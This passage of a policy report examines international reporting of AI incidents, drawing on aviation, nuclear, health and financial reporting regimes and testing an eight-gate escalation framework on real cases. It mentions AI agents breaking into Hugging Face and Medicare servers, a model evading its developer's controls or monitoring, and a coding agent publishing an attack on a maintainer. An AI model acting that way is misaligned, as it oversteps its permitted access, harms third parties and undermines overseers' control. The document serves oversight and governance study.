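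*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, suggested a safe harbour that would protect AI developers from some liability if they report. It also proposed that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office could go a little further without new legislation, by promising to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and to monitor rather than punish them. Their model for a fuller safe harbour is aviation, where whoever reports an incident is protected from sanctions.

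The hard part is deciding which penalties to waive. Protection from regulators' fines alone may not persuade a company that mostly fears lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits would persuade it, but would disadvantage anyone its agent has harmed, who may have had no say in the arrangement. Protection offered by one government may also not bind another. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, and the EU's AI Office has no power to stop a Californian investigator from using what a company has admitted to it. A company that expects governments to share its reports will judge its protection by how the strictest of them would treat it.

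### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses. It also recommends safe harbour pilots to encourage early and candid reports, and better ways to trace an agent's actions to the company responsible. Its proposals on investigations and preserving data complement these, because a short initial report is of limited use if nobody can check it.

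The events of 2026 support extending reporting rules to internal use more clearly than they support any other change. The Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the false police tip all came from models that companies were testing. California already asks large developers for regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But developers decide what to assess, so, as LawAI observes, they can limit what the state learns by looking less closely. The objection to wider reporting is that officials would hold descriptions of unreleased models and of the weaknesses in the systems around them, which spies and competitors would want. That risk is a good reason for strict security at the receiving office, and perhaps for leaving some technical detail on the company's own servers, but a weak reason for telling the government nothing.

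Near misses are harder to deal with, because an agent under test may constantly try forbidden things. LawAI partly addresses this by listing observable events that a developer would have to report whether or not anyone was harmed. These include a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model. LawAI would also require reports of near misses and of anything else that the developer considers important for public safety. This catch-all creates little legal uncertainty because it depends on the company's own opinion, but that also means a company could avoid reporting an event by deciding it wasn't important.

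LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however much computing power went into training them. With more efficient training, a model below California's computing threshold can be as capable as one above it, and can do as much harm if it breaks into someone's servers.

A pilot is a sensible way to start offering safe harbour, because nobody knows how many more reports AI companies would file if they had less to fear. But its results could be misleading. The companies that volunteer will probably be those that already disclose a good deal, and a rise in their reports would be little evidence of how a company that has never disclosed anything would respond. A fairer trial would offer the same protection to every developer under a reporting duty for a fixed period, and compare what they report with what outside researchers find.

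## What aviation, nuclear power, health and finance learned about reporting

US aviation has offered a safe harbour to people who report mistakes for half a century. The idea grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. Approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

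### Confidential reports to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had little reason to confess to it. It therefore agreed to pay NASA, the space agency, which cannot punish them, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

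1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes what happened on a form, with their own details on a separate strip.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. NASA's analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. If the danger is urgent, NASA sends the anonymous version to the FAA and others who need it.

Crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still in them.

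The FAA may not use any other report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. If the FAA learns of the same mistake in another way, for example from radar records, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if four conditions hold: the mistake was inadvertent; it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence; the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and the pilot reported the mistake within 10 days.

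NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in the whole of 2023, according to the agency's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A specialist office can therefore handle about as many reports as the invented dosing tool would generate in 2,000 hospitals if every near miss had to be reported. Few reports lead to urgent action. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246. Most of the value lies in the database, which researchers and airlines can search for patterns.

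NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, and because reporting is voluntary, their number can't show how common a problem is. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

A different weakness became clear after an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that the FAA already had data on repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that the FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's hearing, quotes testimony that FAA managers "often discouraged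 filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Staff could report to NASA in confidence, but NASA, unlike the FAA, could not move a helicopter route. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review the available data in the official cause of the accident.

### Aviation's rules between countries

ASRS is an American system. *Annex 13* (2024), part of the main treaty on civil aviation, sets out what countries owe each other after a crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes these rules.

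Suppose an airliner crashes in Brazil. It was designed in France, assembled in Germany, registered in Ireland and leased to a Kenyan airline. Brazil must notify the other four countries and ICAO "with a minimum of delay", even if it doesn't have all the details yet. Each of the four may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see all the relevant evidence. If Canadians died, Canada may send an expert with narrower rights. Brazil normally leads the investigation, but it can hand it over to another country or a regional body.

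The rest of the timetable is more specific:

- Within 30 days of the accident, Brazil sends a preliminary report to the countries involved and ICAO.
- Those countries have 30 days to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if they ask for more time.
- Brazil publishes the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary.
- A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it will do, or why it will do nothing.

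Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and expressly rules out apportioning blame or liability. Brazil's investigators must be independent of its aviation regulator, and their work must be separate from any court case. Brazil must also withhold cockpit recordings and witness statements from prosecutors and litigants, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the damage to future investigations.

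Annex 13 defines a "serious incident" as a near miss with a high probability of an accident, and states that the difference between a serious incident and an accident "lies only in the result". Countries must investigate both when the aircraft is above 2,250 kilograms.

Flying has become much safer under these rules. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) gives the accident rate as one in 268,703 flights in 2005 and one in 760,000 in 2025, a fall of about 65 per cent. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so investigations don't explain all of the fall.

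Compliance is poorer than that record suggests. IATA, the airlines' association, reviewed the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. Only 63 per cent had completed reports, according to the pilots' federation IFALPA's *Infographic* (2026), so about 75 accidents had none. Searle, IATA's director of safety, suggests that accidents have become so rare that many countries have lost the capacity to investigate them. ICAO has seen some recent improvement, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*.

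Reports can also be missing for reasons other than a lack of capacity. Some countries have ended safety investigations without a final report when an aircraft may have been attacked deliberately, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). The country in charge of the investigation may itself be linked to the attack. In March 2026 ICAO adopted changes to stop investigations from ending this way, but they apply only from November 2028. A country with a conflict of interest will still be able to keep the investigation, because the advice to hand it over is only guidance. Countries can also depart from ICAO's binding standards if they notify it of the differences.

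### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

At 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes worked out that the contamination had come from abroad and asked Moscow about it. That evening the Soviet news agency released a few sentences admitting an accident.

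Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature in Vienna. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed that day. A government must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then what it knows about the cause, the amount released, the weather and any protective measures.

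The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. Countries may report accidents with nuclear weapons but don't have to.

Nuclear accident reporting still depends heavily on governments admitting what happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and suspected the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels over Europe were low, so the Convention may not have required a report. Still, much like Hugging Face in July 2026, the Europeans had good evidence of an event and no admission from whoever caused it.

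The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990 so that officials could explain to the public how severe an event was. The scale runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and 4 to 7 are accidents. A rating depends on harm to people and the environment, loss of control inside the plant, and damage to the layers of safeguards. Because damage to safeguards counts, officials can rate a near miss as high as 3 even if no radiation escapes.

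INES rates large accidents by how much radioactive material they release. Level 7 means a release equivalent to more than several tens of thousands of terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, where one terabecquerel is a trillion atomic decays a second. Measuring a release takes time. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 on 12 April. A neighbouring government that waited for the final rating would have acted a month late. The Convention sensibly doesn't tie the duty to notify to an INES level.

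### Public health and the cost of honesty

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. When a national authority learns of an urgent health event, it has 48 hours to assess it. If the event qualifies, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. Annex 2 of the Regulations supplies the test, which has four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
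2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO of an event if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Whatever the answers, it must also report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. Gomez and colleagues regard this list of diseases as the clearest precedent for reporting some AI events before anyone has confirmed harm.

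In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating a cluster of seriously ill patients for pneumonia of unknown cause. The outbreak was serious and unexpected, so it met the International Health Regulations' test for notifying WHO, whether or not the disease was spreading between people. But WHO first learned of it on 31 December from a notice on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese government for details on 1 January. The Regulations require a country to supply what it has within 24 hours, but China did not reply until 3 January. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome by then, but it did not become public until 11 January. Officials confirmed on 20 January that the disease passed between people.

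How much these delays were due to fear of economic losses is still disputed, and local officials also had superiors at home to worry about. A later case isolates the economic motive better. On 24 November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant to WHO. Within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already present elsewhere. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for detecting variants well, and the next government to find one will know that reporting it can bring travel restrictions.

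The fourth question in the test makes this problem worse because it treats the threat of trade and travel restrictions as a reason to notify, so a country's duty to report is strongest when it has the most to lose. WHO can't fine a country that keeps quiet, but it can use unofficial sources, as it did with Wuhan, and ask the government to confirm what they report. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may share what it knows with other countries. This gives countries less reason to hide an outbreak, but it doesn't compensate them for the losses that reporting can cause.

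### Adding up small failures in finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Gomez and colleagues list several of its numerical thresholds for incidents: more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, an impact in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000. Under the detailed rules, an incident is "major" if it affects a critical service and either meets thresholds of two different kinds or involves a malicious break-in that could cause data losses. The firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later.

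DORA also requires firms to count incidents as one if they happen at least twice within six months and appear to share a root cause. For example, a bank with 500,000 clients might have a payment app that crashes three times in four months because of the same faulty software. Each crash lasts an hour, affects 20,000 different clients and costs €40,000. The bank would count the crashes as one incident that affected 60,000 clients, or 12% of the total, and cost €120,000.

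| | One crash | Three crashes together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients affected | 4% | 12% | More than 10% |
| Cost | €40,000 | €120,000 | More than €100,000 |

No single crash is a major incident. Together they are, and the bank has to report them.

California's SB 53 lacks this rule. The rule has a limit that matters for AI, because each firm adds up only its own incidents. If the same faulty software caused one small crash at each of sixty banks, no bank would have anything to add up or report, so even their supervisor might miss the pattern.

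DORA is too new to have had a failure as well known as Chernobyl, but finance has longer experience with continuing losses such as card fraud. Banks compare these losses with a normal level and raise the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want something similar for the continuing harms they call standing conditions. They point out that such monitoring became possible under the Basel II banking rules only after banks had agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently. AI companies have not reached that stage. OpenAI counts users who show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures conversations that could leave users "disempowered". These categories overlap but are not the same, so the figures cannot be added together.

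### The rules side by side

| System | Trigger | Deadline | Confidentiality | Blame | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | Accident, or serious incident involving an aircraft over 2,250 kg | Notice with minimum delay; final report in 12 months if possible | Recordings and statements protected, with exceptions; final report public | Kept out of the investigation | Binding unless a country notifies a difference; no fines |
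| ASRS | Anything a person thinks unsafe | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA removes names, except for crimes and accidents | Sanctions waived for most honest mistakes | Voluntary |
| Early Notification Convention | Radioactive release that may cross a border and endanger another country | "Forthwith" | Countries may supply details in confidence | Not covered | No penalties |
| International Health Regulations | Two yeses out of four, or any of four diseases | 24 hours after assessment | WHO shares notices with governments before the public | Not covered | No penalties, but WHO can use other sources |
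| DORA | Critical service affected, plus two kinds of threshold or a malicious break-in | 4 hours after classification, 24 after awareness | Supervisors keep reports secret; firms tell clients whose finances are affected | No immunity for reporting | National supervisors can impose penalties |

Only DORA penalizes failure to report, and it governs companies within one legal system. The three sets of rules that bind countries have no such penalties. They rely on governments expecting to need similar warnings from others one day, and on the chance that an unreported incident will be discovered anyway.

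### How much of this would work for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect, largely privately owned and changing fast. Hatz replies that it is still useful to find out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The same approach works for aviation, health and finance.

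AI has very few frontier developers, which makes anonymity harder to protect. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can hide one pilot among many thousands. An anonymous report of an agent escaping from a test of an unreleased frontier model could have come from perhaps half a dozen companies, and the details would often reveal which one. A similar system for AI could still protect the engineer who reports, provided that enough colleagues knew the same facts, but it could seldom hide the employer. The small number of developers does make warnings easier to send. TWA's pilots needed a system that reached a whole industry, while a warning about a dangerous training method might need to reach only a few security teams.

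In US aviation, NASA collects voluntary safety reports and the FAA enforces the rules. This separation would be easier to copy, but few AI regulators have tried. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can fine the companies that report to it, so their lawyers will review every draft report with the risk of fines in mind.

Annex 13 would also fit AI awkwardly because the country where an incident happens would probably lack most of the evidence. When an airliner crashes in Brazil, Brazil has the wreckage, and the French designer needs Brazil's cooperation to see it. If an AI agent broke into a Brazilian hospital's servers, Brazil would have the right to lead the investigation and would hold the hospital's logs, but the model and the record of what the agent was doing would probably be on the developer's servers. Schwab and colleagues note that the most capable models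 come mostly from the United States and China, so one of those two governments would be the "State of Design" in most investigations. Annex 13 requires other countries to supply relevant information on request, and AI investigations would depend on that duty much more than aviation investigations do.

Commercial secrecy is also a bigger obstacle for AI than for aviation. An account of how an AI agent got around its monitoring may reveal how the developer trains its models and secures its systems, whereas a rival airline learns nothing about building a better aircraft from an account of how a crew misread a chart. Hatz cites research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The Early Notification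 Convention requires less disclosure, since a neighbouring country needs to know what radioactive material has escaped and where it is heading but does not need the reactor's blueprints.

AI models also change far faster than aircraft. A type of airliner flies for decades, so a report that takes a year can still prevent another crash. In that year, a developer may have withdrawn an AI model or updated it dozens of times. DORA's sequence of a first notice within hours, a fuller one within days and a final report after about a month suits AI better. But some lessons remain useful after a model is gone. Even if an investigator took a year to report that OpenAI's teams had not shared their warnings with each other, every other developer would still have reason to read the report.

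AI harm has no standard unit of measurement like the becquerel for radioactivity. Some of DORA's measures would carry over, since a developer can count affected users, hours and countries. These measures work well for outages but poorly for psychological harm and for discrimination, where the number of people harmed is itself disputed. INES would be the hardest to copy, because its tenfold steps depend on a quantity that two laboratories can measure and agree on, whereas expert reviewers of AI incidents agreed only weakly on how severe the harm was. The four health questions need no unit of measurement, but a reluctant government could answer no to them.

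Rivalry between the great powers is the most serious obstacle, but it doesn't always prevent agreement. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the treaty that followed Chernobyl in 1986. A Chatham House analysis that Schwab and colleagues summarise argues that meaningful global coordination is blocked while private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments and institutions can't enforce anything. It expects this to change only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Chernobyl fits that account, since governments had a treaty ready five months after the accident. Almost five months after the Hugging Face breach, they have no equivalent for AI, perhaps because the breach hurt nobody and both companies were American.

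The Soviet Union could not have kept Chernobyl secret, because the wind carried fallout to Sweden, but an AI crisis might leave no evidence abroad. If an AI system escapes control inside a military laboratory and never reaches a foreign network, no instrument in another country will detect it. The 1986 negotiators left nuclear weapons out of the duty to notify, and governments would probably insist on leaving military AI out of any similar agreement. That omission would matter more for AI, because an army and a hospital can use the same general-purpose model, whereas a warhead and a power reactor are different machines. A fault that the army discovers and keeps secret may also be present in the model the hospital uses.

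## Deciding when an incident needs an international response

Before a government warns other countries about an AI failure, someone has to decide whether it matters to those countries. Gomez and colleagues wrote a procedure for deciding this. They started with 27 possible considerations and kept eight, which an assessor works through in a fixed order. They left out the culprit's intentions, for example, because it is usually impossible to establish them in the first hours.

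The procedure has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to act together, "alert" means they should share information or lend expertise, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

### The eight gates

1. AI causation: the assessor decides whether an AI system helped to cause the incident, and how confident they are. If confidence is low, the case stays open while someone gathers evidence.
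2. Scope: the assessor drops cases that the applicable law excludes, such as military ones. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own.
3. Immediate triggers: the assessor escalates at once if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if the weights of a dangerous model have leaked and nobody has confirmed their containment, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
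4. Pattern: the assessor looks for recent incidents or near misses with the same root cause. If there are any, the assessor adds up the harm and treats them as one cluster.
5. Harm: the assessor checks whether the harm belongs to one of ten categories, which include injury, privacy and discrimination, and rates its severity from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.
6. Cross-border spread: the assessor escalates if there is confirmed harm in two or more countries. If harm is still spreading across a border, the assessor escalates when stopping it requires action abroad or when the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert.
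7. Irreversible harm: the assessor escalates if the incident has stopped spreading but permanent damage in one country has consequences for others.
8. Near miss: the assessor issues an alert if the harm would have reached 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect systems elsewhere. Anything left is a discard.

According to The Future Society's *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*, participants described incidents as sensors that can reveal when AI is approaching or crossing a "red line". The third gate lists three such lines.

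The fourth gate's definition of "recent" depends on the root cause. The window is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a shared model or training dataset, and 60 days for a shared context, such as how people use companion chatbots. It is 90 days when different models develop the same behaviour independently, because reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate.

At the seventh gate, the assessor considers four things in order: whether someone can stop the harmful process, whether the developer can regain control, whether engineers can restore the model and its data, and whether society can recover. The first may be clear within hours, but the last may not be clear for years. The assessor therefore starts with the worst case that fits the evidence, a rule Gomez and colleagues take from environmental economics. Officials can lower the rating later, whereas starting too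 low could lose time they can't recover.

The fifth and sixth gates need more work. The flowchart escalates any harm rated 4, even if it stays in one country, but Gomez and colleagues also write that a severe incident is a domestic matter if the country can handle it alone. The sixth gate has no minimum severity. Read literally, it would escalate a chatbot's mildly harmful advice to one person in France and another in Spain, along with almost every incident involving a product sold worldwide.

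### Testing the gates on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents to cover the four main dangers in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They added cases of interacting agents and contaminated training data. For each, they worked out whether the framework would have escalated it, at which gate, and on what evidence. They then varied some details to see when the outcome would change.

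| Incident | Deciding gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude against infrastructure in several countries | 5 | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok mass-produce sexual deepfakes | 6 | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves a database exposed | 8 | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | 6 | Escalate |
| A coding agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its work | 8 | Alert |
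| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role | 1 | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets in Gaza | 2 | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting in Canada | 1 | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence runs an influence campaign with generative AI | 5 | Escalate |
| A linked Russian network plants disinformation for AI models to train on | 5 | Escalate |

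The gates worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role. The military case would have been the most severe of the ten, but it was screened out at the second gate. Gomez and colleagues suggest referring such cases to another body and at least keeping a record of them. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether AI had played a part. The case should have stayed open under the rule for low confidence, but it was discarded in the walkthrough. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" outcome. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to make the poison, the case would have been escalated immediately at the third gate.

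This was a desk exercise in which the framework's designers also chose the cases, answered the questions and judged the results. The tenth case is part of the ninth, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Because all the cases were notable enough to attract attention, the test can't show how many ordinary incidents the gates would escalate needlessly.

Other assessors might also have answered differently. Nobody identified the operator of the agent that attacked the maintainer, or the model behind it, yet the walkthrough assumes that the model's developer could still intervene. An assessor who required confirmation of this would have escalated the case at the third gate. The published accounts also differ on the Chinese espionage case. In the short version of the paper it triggers immediate escalation, while in the detailed version it passes the third gate and is escalated because of its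 severity. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the method involves judgement, and want officials, developers and members of the public to try the framework in joint exercises.

### Deepfakes that are each below the threshold

In January 2026, thousands of people were using Grok on the social network X to make sexual images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of nearly two a second.

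AI clearly caused the harm, and no exclusion or immediate trigger applied. A single image would have failed the fifth gate. The users were not working together, so the assessor could not judge their actions as one organiser's campaign.

The fourth gate solves this problem by having the assessor combine the images, since they came from the same capability, used in the same way. The cluster involves toxic content, violations of rights and loss of privacy, but the detailed walkthrough rates it at only 3 because the scale measures loss of dignity poorly. Gomez and colleagues rate it at 4 to 5 elsewhere. The scale also does not adjust for who the victims are, and nearly a tenth of the content that the research group AI Forensics recovered depicted minors.

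The case escalated at the sixth gate because regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations. The seventh gate would also have escalated it, since nobody can take back the images. But this evidence came late, and those regulators did not need an international body to tell them about the problem. Deciding earlier would have depended on figures that only Grok's developer, xAI, held, such as the number of victims and the share of images that showed children.

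### The exposed database of an agent platform

The same month, researchers at the security company Wiz got into a Moltbook database in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and around 1.5 million tokens, the digital keys that let software use an account. An intruder could have used the tokens to impersonate AI agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Wiz told Moltbook, which secured the database within hours.

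At the first gate, the assessors had only low to medium confidence, because the case was arguably an ordinary security failure on a site that happened to host AI agents. It met none of the immediate triggers and matched no earlier pattern. At the fifth gate, they found harm to privacy and a financial element, but nothing severe enough to escalate. They found no cross-border spread and no irreversible harm with effects abroad. The assessment resulted in an alert after they judged, at the eighth gate, that an attacker could have pushed the harm over the threshold and that other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

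That seems sensible, since other platforms needed to check their databases but governments had no joint operation to run. But the sixth gate, applied literally, would have led to escalation, because the assessors had already counted the loss of privacy as harm, and 35,000 addresses on an international website almost certainly belonged to people in more than one country.

The alert is also based on the assumption that Wiz accessed the tokens before anyone else did. Only Moltbook had the access logs that could show whether someone else had copied them. Gomez and colleagues found that the case would escalate if thieves had used the tokens for financial transactions.

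### Four faults in current law

Gomez and colleagues compared their gates with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and found four faults that could leave serious incidents unreported.

Both laws mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, and developers often cannot see that harm. Gomez and colleagues give the Canadian shooting as an example. OpenAI had closed the user's account for violent activity but did not tell the police, because the case fell below its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. Their own framework would not have helped, because it excludes the case on the ground that AI didn't cause the shooting.

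The laws also treat each incident separately, and the fourth gate only partly corrects this. If failures with the same cause occur in January, March and September, the first two count as a cluster and the third as a separate incident. Analysts linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, but the framework has no way to reopen a time window that has closed. Its list of root causes also omits a shared adversary, which was the link between the Russian incidents.

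Developers usually cannot tell whether an incident meets a legal threshold such as "serious harm to a person's health", because they rarely learn what happens to a user's health. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to check but would not cover a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. Gomez and colleagues recommend that lawyers and engineers agree in advance on measurable signs to use in place of the legal terms.

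The last fault is treating a continuing harm as an event. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment", such as a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one in 1,000. Milder forms appeared in one in 50 to one in 70. Neither figure shows how much of the harm the chatbot caused, and these harms have no start date. Because people use these products everywhere, the sixth gate would keep such harms escalated for ever. If officials responded by ignoring them, they would not notice if the harms got worse.

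### Setting a tolerated level

For these standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose adapting a method from banking, in which a normal level of harm is set and departures from it are escalated. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, before regulators could set tolerances.

In an invented example, a developer checks a random sample of one million conversations each month and counts those that meet an agreed definition of severe psychological harm. The count normally averages 400, with a standard deviation of about √400 = 20 from chance alone. On 1 April the developer releases an update that raises the true rate by 10 per cent, to 440 per million.

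| Month | Count | Average of the last three months |
|---|---|---|
| January | 391 | |
| February | 412 | |
| March | 404 | 402 |
| April | 447 | 421 |
| May | 438 | 430 |
| June | 452 | 446 |

An alarm set at 440 goes off in April and June, while one set at 460 doesn't go off at all. A third alarm, which sounds when the three-month average exceeds 435, goes off in June.

The 440 alarm looks best only if we ignore the work of responding to all the other alarms like it. Suppose an international body monitors 50 such counts, covering ten developers and five kinds of harm.

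| Alarm sounds when | False alarms a year | Chance of detecting the 10 per cent rise within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Count exceeds 440 | About 14 | About 87% |
| Count exceeds 460 | About 1 | About 42% |
| Three-month average exceeds 435 | About 1 | About 67% |

Fourteen needless escalations a year could lead governments to ignore later ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where staff must check large numbers of automated alerts by hand. But slower detection allows more harm. If the product handles a billion conversations a month, the update adds 40,000 harmful ones each month. On average, the 440 alarm detects the rise after two months and the 460 alarm after six, which allows about 160,000 more harmful conversations before detection.

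Averaging avoids part of this trade-off because it uses more data, but it can miss a short spike. A month at 490 after two at 400 would set off the 460 alarm, while the three-month average would reach only 430. A sensible system would check both the monthly count and the average. Real counts would also vary more than these, for example when the software that detects harmful conversations changes, so the alarms would need wider margins.

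An overall count can hide harm to a small group. If teenagers have 2 per cent of the conversations and their rate doubles from 400 to 800 per million, the overall rate rises by only 8 per million. Monitoring each group separately would reveal the change, but the additional counts would produce more false alarms. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating harm to vulnerable groups as more severe, using the age and mental health indicators that some developers already have.

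The word "tolerated" also raises a moral difficulty. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's plain-language account of the framework, calls for "acceptable baselines" for non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm. An alarm that responds only to changes would not go off for a high but steady number of deepfakes, or for steady discrimination. A tolerance can reasonably determine when other countries need to get involved, but it should not determine whether victims have a case in their own country.

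### Who should decide

The company that developed the model usually learns of an incident first. It can tell whether the model helped with a weapon, whether the weights have leaked and whether it can still shut the system down, so it is best placed to apply the third gate. But it can't see most of the harm outside its own systems or compare its incidents with a competitor's, and it has the least incentive to report. In the Chinese espionage case, Anthropic developed the model, detected the incident, investigated it and published the findings, and outsiders could not verify its central claims.

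A national authority can draw on hospitals, police, courts and intelligence agencies. These sources matter most when AI companies see nothing unusual. Three of the four database incidents in the Russian cluster left no meaningful signal in any developer's systems, and French government analysts, journalists and media auditors had to connect them. But each authority may see only its own country's part of an incident and may lack the power to act against a company abroad.

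An affected country may also misjudge its own ability to cope. At the sixth gate, the assessor must consider whether that country has enough capacity to respond, which is hard to find out during an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries report on their capacity every year, using 35 indicators. Gomez and colleagues found no equivalent for AI incidents and recommend creating one.

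An international secretariat would be well placed to look for patterns across companies and countries. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central body with access to several developers' data could apply most of the fourth gate. But a secretariat would depend on others to report to it, and governments would have to accept its judgement. Chatham House, a London think tank, lists the legitimacy of whoever is in charge as one factor in whether a crisis leads to effective governance. Another is how the crisis is framed, because governments will accept exceptional measures for a shared crisis that they would refuse for an isolated failure. Declaring an emergency would therefore be a political decision as well as a technical one.

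*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues that the organisations responsible for handling the agent incidents of 2026 were poorly coordinated, and that a designated authority should take charge once an incident is serious enough. It cites the example of Israeli and Jordanian disaster responders, who developed a joint procedure and practised it on a simulated earthquake. Such a procedure has to exist before the emergency, because an AI failure may spread faster than officials can meet. Stock exchanges faced this problem in the "flash crash" of 2010, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value within fifteen minutes, and they now halt trading automatically when prices move too far.

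No single body has enough information to apply all eight gates, so it would make sense to divide the decision. Companies would have to report anything that met an immediate trigger, without judging whether it was serious. National authorities would assess harm in their own countries, and a secretariat would look for patterns and could reopen a case that a company or government had discarded. In the Hugging Face case, a secretariat that received the company's report on 16 July could have asked every frontier developer that day to check its own agents, four days before OpenAI recognised the agents involved as its own.

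## Sending warnings from one country to another

A warning does little good if nobody is watching the inbox it goes to. This happened in Australia in September 2026, after an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurer.

### How the news reached Canberra

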